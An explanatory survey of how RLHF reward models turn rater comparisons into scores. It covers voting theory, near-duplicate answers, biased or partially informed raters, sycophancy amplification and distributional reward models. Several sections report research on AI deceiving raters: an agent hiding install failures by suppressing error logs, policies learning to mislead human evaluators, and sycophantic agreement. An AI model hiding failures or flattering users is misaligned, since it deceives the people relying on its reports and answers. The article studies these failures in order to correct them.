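| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two similar answers now have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. With equal weights, their combined share would have risen from a third to a half. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each rater's utility changes gradually with distance in the space and the data gives accurate win rates for every pair.

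Procaccia and colleagues also tested it on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average score, but after near-duplicates were added, those that focused on art did. Under the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. The test shows that the problem can arise in text with ordinary training, but both the answers and the raters were artificial. They say that it provides no evidence of how common such duplicates are in practice.

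The weights replace an accidental comparison set with a chosen one, so the scores still depend on the set. The weighted loss approximates what the standard loss would give if raters had compared answers spread evenly over the space, and its scores follow a weighted Borda count. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the result still depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one recommends ten times the dose. If the embedding places them close together, the method will treat them almost as duplicates, although raters should value them very differently.

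Voting rules other than Borda count can have a similar weakness. Halpern and colleagues report that adding exact copies of an answer does not affect the outcome of maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning, but that adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### When one function must score every answer

The analysis so far assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. An actual reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so raising one answer's score also changes others. Sharing parameters lets the model score answers that no rater has seen, but it also creates another way for the choice of comparisons to affect the scores.

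Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that, under a broad family of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. This could not happen if every answer could have its own score, given their assumption that each rater has a fixed ranking. An answer that everyone prefers to another beats at least as many rivals for every rater, so it has the higher Borda count.

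An example adapted from their proof uses two features, detail and warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

Two-thirds of raters value an answer by adding its detail and warmth, so they rank X first and Z last. The other third dislike detail and ignore warmth, so they rank the answers in the opposite order. Every comparison therefore splits two to one, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. A linear model produces these scores by giving about 0.47 points per unit of detail and nothing for warmth.

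We can now add a near-copy of each answer. All three copies have 0.01 less detail than the originals, but the copy of Z also has 0.02 more warmth, so every rater prefers it to Z. But the copies barely affect the fit, and the score still depends almost entirely on detail, so the copy of Z scores lower than Z.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain such failures with the idea of a budget. When raters disagree, large score gaps increase the loss because some raters will contradict them, and this limits the size of the feature weights. The comparisons that are most common or involve the largest feature differences then have the most influence on those weights. A unanimous choice between two near-copies has little influence, because getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the loss.

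The failure also does little harm in this example. The score gap between Z and its copy is about 0.004, which changes their relative odds by about 4% when β = 0.1. The theorem proves that a linear model can rank two answers against a unanimous preference, but not that it does so often or by a large margin. Unanimity is also rare in a large group of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and every pair is compared on each principle. A failure would then give the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

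A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and suitable limits on its parameters. Their polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10, which suggests that the failure depends on having more answers than the function can fit freely. The proofs do not cover deep networks like those used as reward models in practice.

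*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from features that fail to distinguish answers, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores can match, and it can grow as the features become richer because they reveal more of the conflicts between comparisons.

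A cycle of three answers, each beating the next two-thirds of the time, illustrates the split. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, they hide the cycle and all the loss is of the first kind. If they can, it is all of the second kind. The total is the same in both cases because the best prediction is 50% for every pair. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, since a model with richer features could ignore the extra ones.

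Changing which answers are compared can help where a more flexible model does not. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear models respect unanimous preferences if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. No single comparison then has an outsized influence on the fit. Real answers will not meet these conditions exactly, but developers could get closer by selecting or reweighting comparisons.

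### Taking a majority vote first

When developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, they replace Borda count with Copeland's rule. The vote turns every win rate p(a, c) into 1 or 0, or ½ for a tie. If all answers are equally common, the sum that gave an answer's Borda count is now the number of rivals it beats plus half the number it ties.

This makes the top position less sensitive to the comparison set. An answer that beats every other by majority vote ranks first whatever the shares are, so extra wordings of the sentence about sleep would no longer displace the plan. When majorities form a cycle, the shares still matter, and adding paraphrases of one answer helps whichever answer beats it. The drawback is that minority votes are dropped from the data before training.

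Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward model to majority votes reproduces the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and a linear function can express it. However, any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority can overrule a unanimous preference. Their alternative considers only rankings that a linear function can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers these rankings can put first, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills the remaining places the same way. This method also reproduces the majority's ranking under the conditions above, but it determines only the order of the answers, not the score gaps that policy training uses.

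### A truthful judge and a robot arm

The examples so far involve raters who disagree. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem that arises even with a single judge who is always truthful. The paper studies a language world model, which takes a description of an action and assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

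In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube towards a target, past an object that it should not touch. Each of the 12 possible outcomes specifies where the cube ends up, whether anything touches the protected object, and whether the cube falls. Nine count as hazards. The result depends on friction, delay and positioning errors that the model can't observe. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these factors to get exact outcome frequencies for each situation. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on these frequencies, and its estimates of the hazard probability on new layouts were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

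Training then continued with comparisons. For each one, the simulation produced an actual outcome, and the judge chose whichever of two candidate descriptions was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry loss used the model's probabilities as strengths, so the predicted chance that outcome i beats outcome j was p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

In a simplified case, a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. A judge comparing "middle" with "left" picks "left" if the cube went left and "middle" if it went right, because "middle" is closer. Every pair of descriptions therefore splits 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when "left", "middle" and "right" each have a probability of one-third. The middle gets a third of the probability even though the cube never lands there and the judge made no mistakes. The actual outcome is a hidden context here,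 and the fitted probabilities reflect how often a description wins rather than how often the event happens.

In the experiment, Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced, and which started with 0.8 points. In one situation, the estimated hazard probability rose to 36.7%, when the true figure was 20%. The model still usually identified the most likely outcome correctly. More comparisons did not reduce the shift, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation and about 38 to 43 points with 64 or more. The minimum of the loss, which the researchers had calculated before training, put 37.9 points on these outcomes.

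The same comparisons contain enough information to avoid the error. Shi and colleagues also trained the model with a likelihood that includes the judge's rule. For each verdict, this method adds up the probabilities of the actual outcomes that would have led the judge to give it. In the cube example, "left" beats "middle" only when the cube goes left, which happens half the time, and "right" beats "middle" equally often, so no probability remains for the middle. In the experiment, this method left only 0.5 to 0.6 points on the absent outcomes in the main setting of 64 comparisons per situation.

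The choice of candidates barely changed the score given to absent outcomes, but it did change how much Bradley–Terry training worsened decisions. Shi and colleagues tried five ways of drawing the descriptions, and the minimum of the loss always put about 38 or 39 points on absent outcomes. Under the main method, which drew mostly from the model's own predictions, the order of the fitted probabilities differed from the ordinary Borda count in 107 of 153 situations. To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers had the robot reject any push whose estimated hazard probability was above 23%, a threshold they had chosen for the original model. They counted a hazard as three times as bad as a success was good. Compared with the method that knew the judge's rule, Bradley–Terry training lowered utility by about 2 percentage points per decision when they drew candidates evenly, but by more than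 6 when they drew nearly all of them from the model's predictions.

In the main experiment, the robot lost an average of 3.2 points of utility on situations from training and 1.3 to 1.8 points on new ones, because it rejected too many safe pushes. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but this required the true frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace. Much of the loss came from four physically impossible outcomes, all counted as hazards. Without them, about 29 points of probability still shifted, but the average loss fell to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero across six runs. When hazards were nine times as bad as a success was good, the excess caution helped at the main budget.

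The experiment used one simulated task, one small model and one judge, with only two runs for most settings. "Absent" means absent from the 80 combinations, and a finer grid of 252 reduced the shift somewhat. Chatbot training also differs because a reward model's scores are not normally used to estimate how often events occur. But calculating the minimum does not involve the model's size, so a larger model trained to convergence on the same comparisons should make the same error. The correction is harder to apply to RLHF because it requires knowing exactly how the judge turns an outcome into a verdict, and nobody knows this for human raters.

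## What does the reward model learn from raters who are misled?

A reward model can go wrong even if all raters want the same thing and the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices exactly. This happens when the raters share a mistaken impression of the answers.

### A bias that fits the model perfectly

Suppose every rater has the same true utility u(x, y), but something about an answer, such as a confident tone, makes it look better than it is by an amount b(x, y). Raters judge by the sum of the two, with the usual random error on top. The probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is then

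P(y₁ over y₂) = σ([u(x, y₁) + b(x, y₁)] − [u(x, y₂) + b(x, y₂)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with u + b in place of u. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + b(x, y) + a constant for each prompt

A bias that favours every answer to a prompt equally only changes the additive constant, which doesn't affect the comparisons. Any other bias becomes part of the score and can't be detected from the comparisons, because the win rates still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the reward model predicts them exactly. Extra comparisons only make the estimate of u + b more precise. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias either, since a shared bias can make them agree on the wrong answer.

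Take a question with two answers, one correct but hedged and the other false but confident, where confidence adds 2 in the rater's eyes:

| Answer | True utility | Bias | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False, confident | 0 | 2 | 2 |

About 73% of raters choose the false answer, since σ(2 − 1) = 0.73, and the reward model learns to score it 1 point higher than the correct answer. If the scores were based on true utility, the correct answer would score 1 point higher instead. With β = 0.1, policy training multiplies the odds of the false answer over the correct one by e¹⁰, about 22,000, when it should have divided them by that number.

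Other raters could produce the same data without making any mistake. If they knew which answer was false but enjoyed a confident tone enough to value it at 2, they would make the same choices, and the confident answer would be the one they wanted. Developers can't tell these two cases apart from comparisons alone. They would need outside information, such as an answer key, which they lack for most of the questions they leave to RLHF.

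The algebra is the same whatever causes the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), for example, considers biases that come from the rater's condition rather than from how an answer relates to the prompt.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI agent that works with files and software tools does many things its rater never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees some observations o, forms a belief about the events s behind them, and chooses according to that belief. The true total value of the events is G(s). The rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that the expected value of G under the rater's belief replaces G(s).

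Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats the choices as judgements of what actually happened. If the events fully determine what the rater sees, the reward model learns

G_obs(s) = average of G over the events that the rater thinks could lie behind the observations

This is how good the events look. The difference G_obs − G plays the part of the bias b.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install a software package called CUDA and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. A rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a skipped step is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of concealment values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at −0.8, and one that shows the error at −5, so training favours hiding failures.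 That would change only if the rater put the chance of concealment above 62.5%, the point at which both logs are worth −5.

Lang and colleagues measure how much raters overestimate or underestimate a policy's results on average. They then define two failures by comparing the policy that RLHF favours with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the RLHF policy's results by more, and the policy looks better to them.
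- Overjustification: raters underestimate the RLHF policy's results by less, but the results are actually worse. The policy pays too much to make good work visible.

Another example illustrates overjustification. The assistant has to install NumPy, which by default reports nothing when installation succeeds. A sceptical rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the step. Training then favours a long, detailed log, although the rater dislikes reading it and the quiet installation was better.

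At least one of the two failures must occur if events determine observations, the RLHF policy is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to raters. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals raters' average overestimation of it minus their average underestimation. The RLHF policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the RLHF policy. Raters must therefore overestimate the RLHF policy more than the best policy, or underestimate it less. The first case is deceptive inflation because the RLHF policy also looks better, and the second is overjustification because it is also worse. Deceptive inflation, as defined, doesn't require intent, and the theorem doesn't quantify the harm.

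If developers knew what raters see and what they conclude from it, they could put those beliefs into the choice formula and try to solve for G. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers G, up to a constant, exactly when every possible change in the values of events would alter the average value, under the rater's beliefs, for at least one observation. The NumPy example meets this condition, but the CUDA example doesn't, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Developers can infer only an average value for those two outcomes from the rater's choices. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors therefore fits the data as well as the true one, and a policy trained on it would still hide failures.

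In four simulated settings based on these examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. When the test is met, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody can list the probability a rater assigns to every possible state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing a rater's belief by how strongly certain features seem to be present, but this work is still theoretical.

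### Biases in trained reward models

Questions with known answers provide the clearest evidence, because researchers can separate how an answer sounds from whether it is right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, most of them near the top of a leading benchmark. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. This is the same kind of error as in the example above, although the experiment doesn't establish that raters caused it.

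The models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The model with the highest rate, an older one based on DeBERTa, chose the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it, so part of its apparent preference for agreement may be instability.

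The direction of the length bias depended on the model. The DeBERTa model rewarded padding, while several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, penalised it. These newer models were more likely to score a wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was wordy. The rewards of all five models also varied slightly with how closely an answer's style resembled that of particular language models.

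#### Do these biases come from raters?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The preferences of four reward models differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked.

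Raters in the training data did favour some of these features. When only one of two answers used lists or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. But on the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently generalised patterns in the training data to pairs where people's choices did not follow them.

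A reward model can favour longer responses even when raters give it no useful information. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on data in which some labels were randomly swapped. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, where the labels carry no information, the correlation between score and length grew from 0.16 to 0.39. Rater bias is therefore only one source of b.

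Researchers know the source of a bias when they plant it in the data themselves. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset, so that flattery became a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer, and then tested reward models on flattering but wrong answers. The standard Bradley–Terry model was vulnerable to the planted bias. Its accuracy on natural examples was also generally the lowest of the methods tested, especially when much of the data was contaminated.

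#### How much agreement do raters reward?

The idea that raters teach models to flatter became prominent with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The paper described each pair of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favored truthful answers.

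*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. In three datasets, including Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's, the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the difference varied in size between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore seem to reward unwarranted agreement only on some kinds of prompts.

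Replacing people with an AI rater doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers using Claude's constitution, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### How policy training magnifies a small bias

The formula for the best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r(x, y) / β). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to work out what happens when a user states a false belief. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Write m₁ for the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing answers, weighted by how often the starting model gives them, and m₀ for the same average over the correcting answers.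 Adding up the formula within each group gives

new odds of agreement = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and a small bias makes every agreeing answer score 0.1 higher than a disagreeing one. Raters who follow these scores choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, which would be hard to notice in a small sample. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e (about 2.7), so the policy agrees 40% of the time. With β = 0.05, it agrees 65% of the time.

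The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agreed in only one of 1,000 answers, the same bias with β = 0.1 would raise that to fewer than three in 1,000, so a model that almost always gives the right answer is partly protected.

When training pressure is weak, whether agreement becomes more common depends on average scores. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can matter more. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 10% score 2. Agreeing answers then score lower on average. With β = 10, the odds of agreement fall by about 2%. Smaller values of β mean stronger pressure, and the odds rise by 28% with β = 1 and by a factor of nearly 50 million with β = 0.1, as the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers that score 2.

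Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap back to raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting answers exactly when the logarithm of their odds of winning a comparison is positive on average. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is especially clear. It then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so agreement scores lower on average. If the model fits only roughly, positive average log-odds still predict a higher average score as long as they are large enough relative to the fitting error.

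To test how common such gaps are, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

A different language model then generated several candidate answers, and the reward model selected the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. The reward model can therefore make a policy more truthful on most prompts and more sycophantic on a large minority.

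### Do policies learn to mislead people?

A careful person might still reject answers that a biased reward model scores highly, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people were fooled too. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After RLHF, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 points on one version of the story task and 18 points on the programming task.

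A later ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the experiment. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. In a rerun with the full stories and a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

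The reviewers repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study. An intermediate test also suggested that the changes to the model and prompts were enough to stop accuracy from falling, even with the stories still cut short. According to the review, Wen and colleagues consider limited information a realistic feature of human evaluation. On that reading, the experiment illustrates the problem Lang and colleagues describe, where training on judgements from someone who can't see the facts rewards appearing to be right. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the relevant information is available to raters.

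### Can better raters solve the problem?

Developers could try to make raters' choices match the assumed model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple delivery game in which people compared short routes. One rater model assumes people add up the rewards along each route, and another assumes they judge how far each decision fell short of the best available one. To check the results, the researchers taught everyone the game's true rewards.

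Showing people the relevant total for each route, or teaching them to calculate it, made their choices fit the intended model significantly better. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. When people moved to a new game after the training, those who had learned to add up rewards still did so, but those who had learned the more demanding method did not keep following it, perhaps because they were tired. A closer fit also did not guarantee better learned rewards. After training in the original game, the learned rewards improved for the more demanding method but not for adding up rewards.

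Clearer instructions can resolve confusion about what to judge, but they can't supply missing facts. A rater who believes a false answer will still choose it when told to reward accuracy. Asking raters for reasons may not expose careless choices either. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices, but on some trials the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps.

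Expertise helps raters, but they still make many errors. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task were students with Python experience who could run the code, yet they misjudged 31% of programs before any RLHF. AI assistance might help raters find errors, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation can lead them to defer to the assistant every time.

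One way to limit this risk is to let an AI rater label the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examines whether an AI fact-checker can help people with the remaining cases. The AI was significantly less accurate than human raters there, so its verdict could mislead them, even if the search results and quotations it collects are useful.

AI raters' reasons also need checking. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that leading generative reward models often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. This happened in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers improved models' accuracy by training them to match the main points of human critiques as well as the final choice. Written critiques carry more information than a single choice, but if the critic was misled, the reward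 model will learn that mistake too.

### Correcting the scores

If developers know which feature causes a bias, they can try to remove its influence from the reward model. Fein and colleagues take the reward model's internal activations for answers with and without the feature, and calculate the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction p, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with activation h, they remove the part that lies along p:

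corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The method reduced the bias against hedging in all five reward models, with almost no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. But the method failed for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

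Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. This reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a reward model built from named behaviours, which lets developers forbid a positive weight on any behaviour they consider undesirable. This constraint prevents the fit from rewarding sycophancy directly, but it can't correct a behaviour that nobody has listed.

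#### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, but the mechanism is general. When a policy can no longer raise its score by writing more, other features that raise the score matter more.

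Standard tests can fail to show whether a correction to the reward model worked, because they use a fixed set of answers, while training moves the policy towards different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes answers worse, even if the true utility of every answer in the set is known. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed was reported with enough evidence to show that it worked. They recommend checking the answers that policies give after training against the corrected scores, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

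#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops policy training from increasing sycophancy. When a user states a false belief, it subtracts the following amount from the score of every agreeing answer:

λ(x) = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

Subtracting this amount divides the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀, which cancels the increase from training. In the example with a lead of 0.1, the penalty is also 0.1, and the policy goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. Among policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy.

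Shapira and colleagues did not test whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF. The penalty does not remove any sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing instead of agreeing explicitly. Developers must also know which user beliefs are false, and misled raters lack that knowledge.

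## Can a reward model learn a range of utilities instead of one score?

Even a corrected reward model gives each answer a single score, so an answer that every rater finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half of them love and half hate. In the same 2023 paper as the Borda theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which fits a distribution of utilities to each answer. They intend the distribution to describe how the answer's utility varies with hidden context, such as who the rater is.

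### Two ways to fit a distribution

In the normal version, the reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which is the spread. The predicted win rate is the probability that a random draw from one answer's distribution exceeds an independent draw from the other's. The difference between two such draws is also normal, so the probability is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

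where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the rater chose a, the loss is

L = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Thurstone's model is the special case in which every answer has the same spread. If answer a's mean utility is 1 higher than answer b's, a wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

Giving each answer its own spread can correct the ranking in the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores put B first, although A has the highest expected utility. The version with normal distributions can match all three win rates almost exactly by giving A a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 1, while B and C have means of 0.0064 and −0.0064 and spreads of 0.007. A now has the highest mean, and its wide spread correctly reflects raters' disagreement about it.

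The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced utility values, u₁ to uₙ, and gives each answer a probability pᵢ for each value. If the rater chose a over b, the loss is

L = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(b) · O(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Here O is 1 if uᵢ is larger than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Unlike a normal distribution, such a distribution can have two peaks, one near the top and one near the bottom, which suits an answer that people either love or hate.

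More data does not remove the spread. If A beats B and C 60% of the time, A will still win 60% of the time after a million more comparisons, and reproducing that rate will still require A's wide spread. Uncertainty from too few comparisons is a different quantity, which shrinks as data accumulates.

### Measuring hidden context in a whole dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a dataset with an explained-variance measure borrowed from regression:

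r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²)

Var(μ) is the variance of the mean utilities across answers. If it is 3 and the average squared spread is 1, r² is 0.75. Differences between answers then account for three-quarters of the variation in utility, and hidden context accounts for the rest. The categorical version uses the mean and variance of each answer's distribution in place of μ and s².

The first test of distributional preference learning (DPL) used simulated answers numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued an answer below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an answer at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its expected utility still equaled its number. A standard reward model's scores followed Borda count instead of expected utility. DPL gave wide distributions to the answers above 0.8, where raters disagreed.

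### The 2023 experiment

The main test used the relabelled HH-RLHF data described earlier, in which the prompt does not reveal whether a comparison was about helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-3.5, which relabelled half of the data, was a noisy rater that agreed with the original rater 63% of the time when both applied the same objective. The researchers then fine-tuned reward models from Llama-2-7B.

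Mixing the objectives lowered r², as the theory predicts. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. DPL therefore detected an objective that nobody had recorded. The level of r² is harder to interpret than the drop, since the normal version gave 0.53 on the mixture and the categorical version gave 0.53 on harmlessness data alone. A developer with only one dataset would have no obvious way to tell whether 0.53 was low. The categorical version's values may be lower partly because the researchers stabilised it with a bonus for wide distributions.

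The second test used 187 pairs of answers, each with one harmful and one safe answer to the same prompt. The researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. With each DPL model, they scored the answers both by mean utility and by a cautious score, the utility that a draw falls below only 1% of the time. For the DPL model that uses a normal distribution, the cautious score is μ − 2.33s, where μ is the mean and s is the spread. If a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, while a safe one has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5, the harmful answer has the higher mean but the lower cautious score, −3.7 compared with −1.2.

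| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, mean | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, 1% quantile | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

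Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when judged by their means, so the whole improvement came from the cautious rule. With that rule, the categorical version made 25 harmful choices, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 percentage points. The normal-distribution version improved by only nine pairs.

The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a policy. Training would push a policy toward answers with high cautious scores, which might include harmful answers that the reward model mistakenly gives a narrow spread.

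### One rater judges both answers

Both DPL losses treat the two utilities as independent draws, as if one person had judged the first answer and a stranger had judged the second. In reality, one rater judges both. Suppose two equally large groups have these utilities:

| Group | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | 1 |
| Second half | 10 | 11 |

If half of the raters value answer a at 0 and answer b at 1, and the other half value a at 10 and b at 11, everyone prefers b and b wins every comparison. But a distributional preference learning (DPL) model with the true distribution of each answer's utility predicts that b wins only 75% of the time. The model treats the two utilities as independent, so b loses in one of the four equally likely combinations, when b is worth 1 and a is worth 10. The version that uses normal distributions, with the true means of 5 and 6 and the true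 standard deviations of 5, predicts 56%. Training will not keep these distributions, because the loss falls as the predicted win rate approaches 100%. It will shrink the standard deviations relative to the gap between the means until the difference between the groups disappears from the model.

Adding 10 to all of a rater's utilities changes none of that rater's choices, so no method could learn the difference from comparisons. Assuming independence therefore loses nothing in this case, but it also rules out patterns that comparisons do reveal.

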